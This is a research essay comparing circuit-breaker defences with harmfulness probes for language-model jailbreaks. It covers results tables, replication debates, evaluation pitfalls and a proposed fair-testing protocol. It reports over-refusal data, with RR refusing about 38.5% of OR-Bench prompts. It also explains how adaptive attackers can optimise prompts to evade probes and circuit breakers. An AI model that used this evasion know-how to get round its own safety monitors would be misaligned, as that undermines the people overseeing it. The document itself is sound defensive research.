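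He also worked out which kind of probe would be equivalent to a circuit breaker. Once a circuit breaker has scrambled the activations at one token, the damage can spread to all later tokens, so the equivalent probe scores every token and acts on the highest score. It should also score the model's answer, since detectors that work on answers were known to be stronger than those that work only on prompts.

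Roger expected some attacks to make circuit breakers look better than they were. GCG and similar attacks follow gradients, which are of little use when activations are scrambled, as with the 2018 image defences that hid the gradient. He thought an attacker could get around this by training a probe to imitate the circuit breaker's internal classifier and then attacking that probe. A fair test would compare this attack with one aimed at both a model and its detection probe.

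Roger's other reason was the record of this kind of research. An overlapping team had developed RMU, the unlearning method that preceded RR, and two outside researchers, Sam Marks and Oam Patel, found a much simpler version within days of its release. Roger also pointed out that RMU was supposed to remove knowledge but changed the weights in only 3 of the model's 32 layers, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

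The reply came from a user called Dan H, evidently Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author and a co-designer of one of the 2016 image detectors. He said the team had thought of trying detection a few times but hadn't got around to it. He thought a detector might do about as well, which would be fine with him because he cared much more about performance than about the style of a method. He added that hundreds of papers had tried to detect adversarial attacks and none had achieved results like these.

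Hendrycks was less willing to accept the criticism of RMU. The simpler version used a distance with two terms instead of three and performed the same. But he conceded that he had come to see RMU as a kind of internal tripwire that removes only a little knowledge.

They also disagreed about what would count as success. Roger gave an 80% chance that someone would find a good text-only jailbreak for Cygnet, the strongest of the paper's models, within three months. Hendrycks replied that lasting more than a day would already be a tremendous advance. His own team had needed about a week to find a jailbreak by hand. He added that he might test a probe that weekend and update the paper.

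### The probe baseline

About a month later, Zou and colleagues released their code and added a comparison with probes. They presented harmfulness probing (HP) as a form of circuit breaking, because their definition covers monitoring harmful activations as well as redirecting them.

They trained a linear probe and an MLP probe (with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units) for each model on the same two sets of text they had used for RR. The probes used activations from layer 16 of Mistral-7B and from the final layer of Llama-3-8B, and they learned to classify each token of an answer by the set it came from. One flagged token stopped an answer, so they set the threshold at which each probe would cause about as many refusals of harmless WildChat requests as RR did.

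The table shows the refusal rate on harmless requests, followed by the attack success rate (ASR) in each of the five settings. Lower is better for both measures.

| Model and defence | Harmless requests refused | Plain request | Prompts written by people | Reused tree-search prompts (TAP-T) | Optimised strings (GCG) | Altered input embeddings | Average ASR, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
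| Mistral, no defence | 2.0% | 57.8% | 77.4% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 92.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral, linear HP | 3.6% | 16.6% | 7.4% | 27.5% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 19.0% |
| Mistral, MLP HP | 3.6% | 12.5% | 5.2% | 26.2% | 14.6% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral, RR | 3.4% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 11.2% | 15.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3, no defence | 2.2% | 12.4% | 8.3% | 17.4% | 44.5% | 80.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3, linear HP | 6.2% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 16.8% | 9.0% |
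| Llama-3, MLP HP | 6.2% | 5.8% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3, RR | 6.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 9.6% | 3.1% |

Two of the published averages for Mistral don't match the individual results. The linear probe's five results average 17.2%, not 19.0%, and the undefended model's average 80.4%, not 80.6%. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking, but the first may make the linear probe look worse than it was.

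RR had the lowest average ASR on both models. On Llama-3 it also did best in every setting, and its average ASR was less than half the MLP probe's. On Mistral the MLP probe did better than RR against human-written prompts and altered embeddings, but both differences are small enough that they could easily be chance. The published percentages move in steps of about 0.4 points, which implies roughly 240 requests per setting, so the probe's advantage was about four requests in one case and six or seven in the other.

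Part of RR's lead over the MLP probe on Mistral comes from plain requests for something harmful, with no attack involved. On these requests, the probe missed more than a fifth of Mistral's harmful answers and nearly half of Llama-3's. Llama-3 answers few such requests, and the ones it does answer may be borderline cases that are hard for any classifier. Excluding plain requests shrinks the gap from 3.1 to about 2 points on Mistral but hardly changes it on Llama-3.

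The test was easier on the probes in one respect, because attackers who used GCG or altered embeddings could optimise directly against the model with RR but did not know about the probes or try to evade them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this, and RR still did better in three of the four comparisons that involved these attacks. These results do not show how the probes would have done against an attacker who targeted them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of those that an adaptive attacker had modified.

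Zou and colleagues attributed the probes' good results largely to monitoring the whole answer as the model writes it, which they called a key idea in circuit breaking. They are probably right about the cause, but the idea wasn't new, since Roger had scored every token of an answer in 2023.

### Roger's replication

Roger spent a day running experiments with the released code and then marked his prediction as false. He thought the linear probes were reasonable. The researchers had picked the best layer for each model, taken the maximum score across the answer's tokens and applied strong regularisation. He noticed that they had accidentally trained the probes on less data than RR, but correcting this made no significant difference.

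His own runs showed that the way of combining token scores mattered a great deal, with the maximum far ahead of the mean. He had assumed that a linear probe with strong regularisation would be enough, and it wasn't. (The mean later worked well for Bailey and colleagues, but on answers that were harmful throughout.)

The paper's attacks placed their optimised text after the request. Roger also expected attacks on RR to work much better with that text before the request, as they had against RMU. On 50 requests, altered embeddings succeeded 56% of the time when placed before the request and 50% when placed after it, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few requests. He found no clear improvement with ordinary text either.

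Both of those rates are far above the 9.6% that Zou and colleagues reported for altered embeddings. Roger traced the gap to the judging, because he relied on the automatic judge alone, while Zou and colleagues also checked its verdicts by hand. This matters more for RR than for HP, because automatic judges sometimes count RR's half-finished nonsense as a successful attack, whereas HP leaves no answer to misjudge. With the automatic judge alone, RR would probably have lost the embedding test on Llama-3 by a wide margin. The manual check is justified, but it makes the ranking in this setting depend partly on the judgement of RR's own developers.

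Talking to the Llama-3 model with RR also surprised Roger. From the training data, he had expected the protection to be narrow, but it extended well to new kinds of harmful request. The worst oddity he found in about a dozen prompts was that the model declined to write a persuasive article for a US military draft but was willing to argue against one. He also found that the model rarely interrupted itself partway through an answer, as the paper's main diagram suggests it should, and far more often just refused. Roger concluded that RR had produced a surprisingly strong classifier of harmful prompts, though he couldn't say why it was better than classifiers that other researchers had trained for that purpose.

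He still expected the two methods to perform equally well if somebody put as much work into probes as Zou and colleagues had put into RR, trying different datasets, losses, nonlinear probes and combinations of layers. He would be surprised if training a model to scramble its activations generalised better than training a classifier directly. If the methods did perform equally well, he thought developers should choose whichever they were more comfortable with. He preferred classifiers, which he found cleaner and easier to control, but acknowledged that RR might need less fiddling.

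This claim is weaker than his first and harder to refute, because any probe that does worse might have needed more work. But he didn't use it to excuse the failed prediction. He said that Zou and colleagues had not been obliged to try an elaborate probe as a baseline if it needed as much tuning as RR to match RR's performance.

### More parameters

One obvious explanation for RR's lead is that it trains far more parameters. On Llama-3-8B, an MLP probe of the size used for HP has about 264,000 parameters, and a linear probe has far fewer. RR's adapters have about 27.5 million at rank 16, roughly 100 times as many as the MLP probe. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used that rank to retrain RR on newer models.

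The adapters can also change the earlier layers so that they compute something more useful for recognising harm, whereas a probe can only use the information that the model already computes at one layer.

In Zou and colleagues' results, the MLP probe beat the linear probe in all ten comparisons, as one would expect if size mattered. *Before the Last Token* (2026), however, found that wider probes did not reliably detect more jailbreaks. Extra width made little difference on Llama and Mistral models, and the wider probe did worse on OLMo3. These probes used only the prompt's last token, so they may have lacked information that extra width could not supply. But the MLP also did hardly better than logistic regression when Bailey and colleagues applied probes to answers.

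In a more direct test, Roger trained a classifier that could adapt the model through LoRA, the adapter method that RR uses. It did worse than the linear probe, and he suspected overfitting. Even a weakly regularised probe could separate the harmful and harmless training texts very easily, so a larger classifier could fit them in many ways that wouldn't generalise to new text. Roger made only a quick attempt and didn't search much for good settings, so the result shows that extra parameters don't automatically help, but it doesn't rule out that they could.

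### Better tuning

Zou and colleagues worked on RR's data, losses and schedule for the original paper, while the probes were added within weeks. Some of the choices in HP look as if they could be improved.

HP learned to label every token of a harmful answer as harmful, including words such as "the" that occur just as often in harmless text. In use, however, only the highest score counts, so much of the probe's training went to tokens that should never determine the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this with two features that HP lacked, averaging scores over a window of 16 tokens and weighting the training loss towards the tokens with the highest scores. When Anthropic's researchers removed these features, their linear probes became much worse.

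Bailey and colleagues' results also suggest that a better probe than HP could be trained on this data. Their MLP probe on answers caught 97% of successful GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B at a false positive rate of 1%. Judging by how far it reduced the ASR, the MLP version of HP caught only about 80%. One reason may be that Bailey and colleagues combined scores from many layers, while HP used one. But their task was also easier, because their test texts came from the same sources as the training data, whereas Zou and colleagues tested on HarmBench and WildChat. These two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from the probe and how much from the test.

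Roger suspected that RR's real advantage was its settings, which he described as very good and easy to transfer between models. Later work only partly supports this. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* kept RR's layers and schedule when applying it to Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models, but trained for 500 steps instead of 150 because preliminary experiments indicated that RR needed longer training than the original paper claimed. It also used a different learning rate for each model family. RR therefore needs some tuning on a new model, as a probe does.

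### A better classifier inside the model

The third possibility is that RR's training produces a better harmfulness classifier inside the model than a probe trained on the original model. Roger's argument already assumed that such an internal classifier exists, but he had not expected it to be better than a probe.

Bailey and colleagues found some evidence that this internal classifier exists. An attack they optimised only to jailbreak the RR model also got past many of the separate probes they had trained on that model. They suggest that the attack worked by evading an "implicit harmfulness detector", and that the probes relied on similar signals. This fits Roger's account, although the attack did not evade every type of detector. The finding also doesn't show that the internal classifier is better than a probe.

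RR may have done better because it made fuller use of the data. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as the answer, but they trained HP only on the tokens of answers, so only RR was trained directly on harmful requests. This would help explain why RR refused so many requests outright, and why it led by so much on plain requests, where the harm is easiest to recognise in the prompt. If this is the reason, a developer could remove much of the gap by adding a second probe for prompts, though Zou and colleagues did not test that combination.

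The rerouting loss may also give a better training signal than a classification loss. A probe has little left to learn once it can separate the two sets of text, which is easy with thousands of dimensions. RR has to move every harmful activation to a right angle to its original direction, so the adapters keep learning from examples that a classifier would already label correctly. That might force the model to use more general features of harmful text. This is a guess, but it would answer Roger's doubt about how training on an indirect target could beat training on the real one.

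Roger's earlier point about gradients may explain part of RR's lead. On Llama-3, RR's largest lead over the MLP probe was against GCG (2.5% versus 9.1%), the attack whose search scrambled activations would obstruct most. If the search failed even though working attacks existed, the low figure would overstate RR's protection. This can't explain the whole lead, because RR also did better than the probe on plain requests, which involve no search, and on TAP-T prompts, which were reused from attacks on other models.

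### The same adapters with a classification head

In the discussion of Roger's replication, another commenter proposed an experiment that would separate some of these explanations. The developer attaches exactly the same adapters as in RR, adds a linear classifier (the classification head) at one of the layers, and trains them together. The retain loss stays, but a classification loss replaces the rerouting loss. With r′(x) as the adapted model's activation, and with x_s and x_r as harmful and retained text, one way to write this is

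$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\lVert r(x_r)-r'(x_r)\rVert_2 ,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}=\log\!\big(1+e^{-z(x_s)}\big)+\log\!\big(1+e^{z(x_r)}\big),\qquad z(x)=w\cdot r'(x)+b .$$

The score z(x) should be high on harmful text and low on retained text, and the operator uses it like any other probe score.

Roger first objected that this would double the compute needed to run the model, because he assumed it would take one pass with the adapters to classify the text and another without them to write it. The commenter pointed out that one pass is enough, because the retain loss keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text almost unchanged and the developer can merge the adapters into the weights after training. Roger agreed that this might work. His own LoRA classifier had not included a retain loss, and he thought adding one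 might reduce the overfitting.

If this classifier matched RR, the extra parameters would be enough to explain RR's lead. If it still lost with the same parameters, data and amount of tuning, rerouting would have to contribute something that classification doesn't.

The exchange did not cover the possibility that training in this experiment also disrupts the model's harmful answers by accident. This could happen because nothing in the loss keeps the activations on harmful text from changing. The control would then be partly a circuit breaker. Testers could check for this by measuring the attack success rate with the classification head switched off.

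As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains both defences on the same data. The closest work is a 2025 paper from Anthropic, where Roger was one of the researchers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only a model's final layer to detect jailbreaks. This detector outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, while linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the model's size. Extra capacity can therefore help a detector when researchers train it carefully, which makes Roger's failed attempt look less decisive. But retraining only the final layer leaves the processing in earlier layers unchanged, whereas RR's adapters alter it, and the researchers compared their detector with other classifiers, not with circuit breakers.

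No later study seems to have repeated the original comparison either. Researchers have mostly compared RR with other ways of retraining a model, and probes with other detectors. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026), for example, tests a probe against the method it introduces. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B almost perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless but alarmingly worded ones (AUC 0.982). When the researchers put a fixed role-play jailbreak in front of the prompts, the AUC fell to 0.431, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that linear probes learn the boundaries of particular datasets and fail on unfamiliar attacks. This result raises serious doubts about probes that score prompts, but HP scores the answer, where disguising the prompt has less effect.

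Anyone who repeats the comparison will also have to choose which version of RR to use. *AnchorRep* (2026) compared the Llama-3 model that Zou and colleagues released with one its researchers trained using the official recipe. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the released model scored 7.20 and the original Llama-3 scored 6.44, although safety training usually lowers such scores slightly. The retrained model scored 0.18 below the original. (The scores are lower than those in the 2024 paper partly because Llama-3 was the judge.) The researchers did not investigate the cause. If some step outside the recipe raised the released model's score, the model's robustness may also depend on that step, and comparing it with a probe trained on the published data would be unfair.

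## What does a fair comparison have to hold equal?

Choices other than the version of RR could also decide which defence does better. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates (ASRs). They draw a parallel with medical trials, where comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one wouldn't show which drug was better, however many patients took part.

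An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the chance that an attack succeeds. That chance depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers make, what access they have, and how many tries they get. Two ASRs are comparable only if all of these match and the judge and test requests give accurate estimates.

A fair comparison also requires the defences to place the same burden on ordinary users. If researchers want to credit the method rather than the work that went into it, they also have to match the training data and tuning.

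### Training data

A fair comparison trains both defences on the same examples. If one gets better examples, a tester may mistake the benefit of the data for a benefit of the method. The borderline harmless examples that Lu and colleagues used in X-Boundary, for instance, might help a probe as much as they help rerouting, so a tester who gave them to only one defence would learn little about either method.

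Using the same files isn't quite enough, because the methods may train on different parts of them, as RR and HP did with the users' requests. The training data should also differ from the test data by the same amount for both methods. Zou and colleagues filtered out training examples that shared too much wording with HarmBench, but a paraphrase of a test request can pass such a filter. Both defences then train on the paraphrase, which helps a defence that memorises topics more than one that learns something general about harm. Testers can check for this by leaving whole categories of harm out of the training data.

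A company choosing a defence has less reason to care about equal data, because it wants to know which finished system works better. If probes can use a cheap source of examples that RR can't, that is an advantage. The tester should therefore set the same budget for both defences and allow it to be spent differently on each. This can produce a different winner from a test that uses equal data.

### Tuning and size

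A developer who tries many settings and reports the best one benefits from luck as well as skill. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, with a true ASR of 7%, and the developer measures each on 240 requests. Chance alone moves each measurement by about 1.6 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 will typically be near 4%. A rival method with the same true ASR but only one setting would show about 7% and look much worse.

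To keep lucky settings from inflating the results, a comparison should choose settings on one set of requests and report results on another, as Zou and colleagues did for RR. A longer search can still find settings that are really better, so the number of settings tried has to match too. That number is hard to count accurately, since a method's designers have usually tried many versions before they start keeping records.

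One way to equalise the number of parameters is to widen the probe until it is as large as RR's adapters, but extra width didn't reliably help in *Before the Last Token*. A better control is the classifier that uses the same adapters as RR, which came up in the discussion of Roger's replication.

### False positives

Any detector can catch more attacks if its operator accepts more false alarms. Suppose a detector's scores on harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0, its scores on harmful requests follow one with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the threshold τ that gives a chosen false positive rate (FPR) and the share of attacks missed are

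$$\tau=\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR}),\qquad \text{missed}=\Phi(\tau-3).$$

The table adds a second detector, B, whose scores on harmful requests have a higher mean (4.5) but also a larger standard deviation (2).

| False positive rate | Threshold | Attacks missed by A | Attacks missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 54% | 24% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 25% | 14% |
| 2.2% | 2.01 | 16% | 11% |
| 6.2% | 1.54 | 7% | 7% |
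| 38.5% | 0.29 | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Detector A is the same in every row, yet its miss rate falls from 25% to 0.3% as the FPR rises from 1% to 38.5%. If one paper tested it at a 1% FPR and another at 6.2%, the second paper's defence would seem more than three times as good.

Matching at a single rate can also mislead. The two detectors are equally good at 6.2%, the rate at which Zou and colleagues compared RR with probes on Llama-3, but B is better at lower rates and A at higher ones. Comparing AUCs can mislead too, because A has a slightly higher AUC (0.983 against 0.978) but misses more than twice as many attacks as B at 0.1%, the rate Anthropic uses.

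RR makes this harder to test because it has no threshold. Each training run gives one combination of ASR and refusal rate. To compare the defences at several refusal rates, a tester would have to train several versions of RR, for example with different values of α or different numbers of steps.

The threshold also has to be set for the exact version of the model being tested. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, a 2026 paper, kept probes fixed while the models beneath them received ordinary updates. The AUC hardly changed, but the false positive rate shifted, and it shifted more after safety-oriented fine-tuning than after general fine-tuning of the same strength. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A tester who adds a probe to a model with RR therefore has to reset the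 threshold after the RR training.

Models that refuse nearly all dangerous prompts can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which scores leading models on biology prompts, nine models refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. The share of harmless prompts they refuse ranges from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

### OR-Bench or WildChat?

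A false positive rate depends on the set of harmless requests used to measure it, and for RR the choice of set makes a large difference. Zou and colleagues found that RR raised Llama-3's refusals from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 WildChat requests. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post by the research group Confirm Labs, reported a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 prompts designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into five that sound harmful but aren't. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The vote lets through about 16% of harmful prompts, but few of the rewritten prompts are harmful before the vote, so Cui and colleagues estimate that at most 1.8% of the final set is harmful. Mislabelled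 prompts therefore can't explain a refusal rate of 38.5%.

A commenter on the Confirm Labs post asked why the two sets disagreed so much. One of the post's authors then ran five models on both.

| Model | 200 WildChat requests | OR-Bench sample |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RR | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
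| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Zou and colleagues' result held up on WildChat, where RR refuses less than half as often as Claude 3 Opus, but on OR-Bench it refuses four times as often. The OR-Bench percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of about 200 prompts. If so, RR's true refusal rate on OR-Bench is probably between 32% and 45%.

The post's author preferred OR-Bench after reading the WildChat prompts that at least one model had refused and concluding that most of these refusals had nothing to do with danger. For example, Claude models declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and some answers that were counted as refusals only asked for clarification. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench for a related reason: randomly chosen natural prompts produce very few refusals, so they reveal little about which requests a model will refuse.

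The author also found that RR reacted to alarming words in harmless requests. The model refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and asked for treatment "without breaking the law". Another commenter objected that this couldn't be the whole explanation, since RR also caught harmful requests with no such words, including some in French.

WildChat is also a reasonable test, because it contains what people really asked a chatbot, whereas a language model wrote the OR-Bench prompts to trigger refusals. If one real request in a hundred resembles an OR-Bench prompt, RR's extra 34.5 points of refusals on OR-Bench would raise an operator's overall refusal rate by only about 0.35 points. One commenter didn't mind if a model refused an innocent request that was worded suspiciously. The post's author replied that moving the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests is the easiest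 way to stop more attacks, so a gain in robustness looks smaller when the line has moved a long way.

The normal-distribution example helps separate these two effects. With the threshold at 1.54, detector A flags 6.2% of ordinary requests, and it would flag 38.5% of borderline ones if their scores averaged about 1.25. One detector can therefore produce both of RR's figures. But if RR had only lowered the threshold of a detector that Llama-3 already contained, the original model, which refused 2.2% of ordinary requests, should have refused about 22% of borderline ones, and it refused 4%. The calculation is crude, and the two groups counted refusals differently, but it suggests that RR also made the model worse at telling borderline requests from harmful ones.

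A fair test should use both sets. WildChat gives a better estimate of how much a defence impairs ordinary use, and OR-Bench tests whether it can distinguish harmful prompts from those that only look harmful. Cui and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Many of the jailbreak defences they tested raised over-refusal considerably.

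In the head-to-head test, Zou and colleagues matched the probes to RR on WildChat alone, so the comparison lacks the probes' refusal rate on OR-Bench. If that rate is below RR's 38.5%, matching on OR-Bench would let the probes use a lower threshold and stop more attacks, which could reverse the ranking. If it is higher, RR's lead would grow.

Even on WildChat the match was loose. A refusal rate of 6.2% on 500 requests means 31 refusals, with a standard error of

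$$\sqrt{\frac{0.062\times 0.938}{500}}\approx 0.011 .$$

A defence that refuses 31 of the 500 requests could plausibly have a true refusal rate between 4.4% and 8.7%. Detector A would miss 10% of attacks at the lower end of that range and 5% at the upper. If RR and a probe each refuse 31 requests, but not the same 31, their true rates could differ by about 3 points in either direction. A tester needs about 9,000 requests to measure a rate near 6% to within half a point.

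### What the attacker knows and can spend

An attack that somebody designs against the model alone finds prompts that make the model comply. If there is also a probe, the attacker needs a prompt that makes the model comply and keeps the probe's score below its threshold. Such prompts may exist in large numbers, but an attacker who isn't looking for them will find one only by accident. The measured ASR then understates the weakness of the system. An attacker with full knowledge would instead search for a prompt x that minimises something like

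$$L_{\text{model}}(x)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;S(x)-\tau\big),$$

where the first term is small when the model complies, S is the probe's score for the exchange, τ is its threshold and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

An attack on a model with a circuit breaker already targets the whole defence, because the circuit breaker is inside the model. The error in that case would come from the obstructed search that Roger described.

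Zou and colleagues' results suggest that RR may have hampered GCG's search. GCG requires the model's weights and PAIR requires only a chat window, but an attacker with the weights can also run any attack that needs only a chat window. GCG succeeded more often than PAIR against the undefended Llama-3 (44.5% versus 18.7%) but less often against Llama-3 with RR (2.5% versus 7.5%), and the order reversed on Mistral too. This doesn't prove that the search was hampered, since gibberish prompts may be easier to disrupt than fluent ones. Either way, 2.5% is not a safe estimate of how often an attacker with the weights could succeed.

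Both defences therefore probably look stronger in these tests than they are, and we have no reason to expect the two overestimates to be the same size. A fair comparison needs attackers who know as much about one defence as the other and put equal effort into beating each. The resulting attacks may look quite different, so running an identical attack on both doesn't fix the problem.

The number of tries matters as much. Suppose every harmful request has a 2% chance of working on each try against one defence, while against another, 2% of requests always work and the rest never do. Both defences have an ASR of 2% on a single try. After 100 tries per request, the first has an ASR of 87% and the second still has 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder form of this on 100 harmful prompts. When they made the model's output more random, the average success rate on one try hardly changed except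 at the highest settings, but the success rate varied much more from prompt to prompt, which changes the ASR after repeated tries.

It is expensive to measure success over thousands of tries directly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) adapts a method called SABER, which assumes that the requests' chances of success follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. The expected ASR after N tries is then

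$$\mathrm{ASR}@N = 1-\frac{\mathrm{B}(a,\,b+N)}{\mathrm{B}(a,b)},$$

where B is the beta function. The tester estimates a and b from perhaps 100 samples and can predict the ASR after 1,000 tries.

Attack success may well grow faster with repeated tries against some defences than against others. John Hughes, an adversarial robustness researcher, reported some evidence that circuit breaking slightly changes this growth rate, as well as the starting level of success. The defence that does better after one try might therefore do worse after a thousand.

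*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an attack whose success rate against one model rose from 24% to 74% when the attackers changed one setting. If a tester tunes an attack on the undefended model and reuses those settings against every defence, the defence that changes the model most may look stronger simply because the settings no longer suit the model.

### Who decides whether an attack worked

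Let π be the true ASR, r the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The tester measures

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi).$$

When a defence is good, π is small and the second term dominates. With r at 90% and f at 5.8%, a true ASR of 2% is measured as 7.5%, and a true ASR of 5% as 10%. The better defence lets through 60% fewer attacks but appears to let through only 25% fewer.

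Those are the error rates of a good judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human labels on two sets of answers. On the first set, 400 answers that included refusals, JADES did best, with 92.3% accuracy and the 5.8% false positive rate used above. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% accuracy and the HarmBench judge 88.3%. The second set, of 330 answers, was harder because it contained no outright refusals. On that set, the JailbreakBench judge was right about only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks.

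*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automatic judges. It uses over 6,000 human labels for answers from four open models under attack, and finds that four judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had already scored as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. This is probably the main reason for the difference from Mu's results. The finding shows that automatic judges are nearly useless on doubtful cases, but it doesn't mean that half of all their verdicts are wrong.

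RR produces more doubtful cases than HP, because when it blocks an attack its output is half-finished nonsense rather than a plain refusal. Suppose RR's true ASR is 3% and the judge wrongly counts 15% of its failed attacks as successes, while HP's true ASR is 7% and the judge never misreads its refusals. With r still at 90%, RR's measured ASR would be 17% and HP's 6%, which reverses the true ranking. Neither Mu nor *Coin Flip* included a model with a circuit breaker, so the value of f for half-finished answers is unknown.

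Best-of-N attacks can unintentionally make the problem worse, because the attacker collects many answers to each request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. Among thousands of answers, at least one is likely to fool the judge without being harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its declared successes that are real. In the example above, the precision is 24% for the defence with a true ASR of 2% and 45% for the one with 5%. Since precision depends on the defence, testers have to estimate it separately for each one, using human labels. The correction also leaves out the successes that the judge missed.

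### What counts as a stopped attack

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for scoring attacks that partly succeed. An attack can end in a refusal, in garbled text, or in an answer that breaks off after some of the harmful content has appeared. HP counts as a successful defence in the last case because Zou and colleagues replaced the whole answer with a refusal. But if the user sees the text as the model writes it, and the probe has an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmful token, half of the harmful answers will show at least about 69 tokens before they stop. That could be enough for a short recipe. A circuit breaker that acts late can also let harmful text through before it disrupts the answer.

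A fair comparison grades whatever text reaches the user by how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm. A yes-or-no measure of refusal can't detect when a model hedges and then helps anyway. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, 2026) found that nine of 18 leading models often did this on biology prompts with both peaceful and dangerous uses. *MetaBreak* (2025) describes a judge that missed harmful text when the answer ended with a refusal, and a system that cuts an answer off and adds an apology would produce answers of this kind.

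Testers also have to agree on which attacks to count. One detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output but only 81.5% of all attempts, at the same 1% false positive rate. Missing an attempt that would have failed anyway does no direct harm. Bailey and colleagues reported the share of successful jailbreaks that their probes caught, while Zou and colleagues reported attack success rate (ASR) over all requests. These measures are easy to confuse. A probe that catches 95% of successful jailbreaks leaves an ASR of 2.2% if the attack works 44.5% of the time on the undefended model.

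### A protocol

The following test would meet all of these conditions. It uses small open models, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a newer one, so a university group could afford it.

1. Before any training, the organisers publish the threat model, the harmful requests, the grading rules and the planned analysis. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an ASR of 3.1% from one of 6.8%, the averages that Zou and colleagues reported for RR and the MLP probe on Llama-3, they need about 540 requests for each attack.

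2. The organisers supply one set of harmful text and one of harmless text, including borderline requests. Every defence may train on all of it, both prompts and answers. Two categories of harm appear only in the test.

3. People who believe in RR tune RR, and people who believe in probes tune the probes. Each side may try 40 settings on a separate validation set. For RR this takes about 13 hours on one A100, at 20 minutes per run. The organisers also test the undefended model and a classifier with the same adapters as RR.

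4. The organisers match the defences on the refusals they add, meaning harmless requests that the undefended model answers properly and the defended one doesn't. (Llama-3 alone refuses 2.2% of WildChat requests, so no defence built on it could reach a total of 1%.) They match at 1 and 4 added points on 10,000 WildChat requests, then repeat the comparison with the defences matched on 2,000 OR-Bench prompts. Thresholds come from separate requests of the same kind. RR's side submits a version for each target.

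5. Attackers work at three levels. They know nothing about the defence, or they know its design but have only a chat window, or they have all the weights, including the probe's, and its threshold. Each team gets the same time, computing power and number of tries against every defence, and earns a reward for each request it breaks. The organisers report the ASR after 1, 10 and 100 tries.

6. The organisers replay every successful prompt against all the other defences. If a prompt that someone found on the undefended model or on the classifier also breaks RR, it counts against RR, even if a direct search on RR failed. This limits the benefit that a defence gets from obstructing the search.

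7. Graders see only the text that would have reached the user, once with the answer held back until it is complete and once with it displayed as the model writes. They don't know which defence produced it, though garbled text will sometimes give RR away. An automatic judge screens everything, and people grade all the successes it declares and a random sample of the failures for each defence, so that the organisers can correct for both kinds of error.

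8. The organisers publish the code, the trained defences and every graded answer, with the dangerous details withheld from the public and open to other researchers on request.

The last step matters because errors in evaluation code can invalidate a comparison. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) compared several activation-based defences across seven models, but later added a note that errors in the evaluation code had left the experimental results unsupported. The code was public, so other researchers can see what went wrong and rerun the tests.

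## Does either defence hold when the attacker knows about it?

That protocol is only a proposal, but outside researchers have attacked each defence separately, knowing how it works, and neither held against the best-equipped attackers.

### The outside tests

With full access to the weights, Schwinn and Geisler reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on both published circuit-breaker models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also reached 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench requests, using text prompts and a large computing budget.

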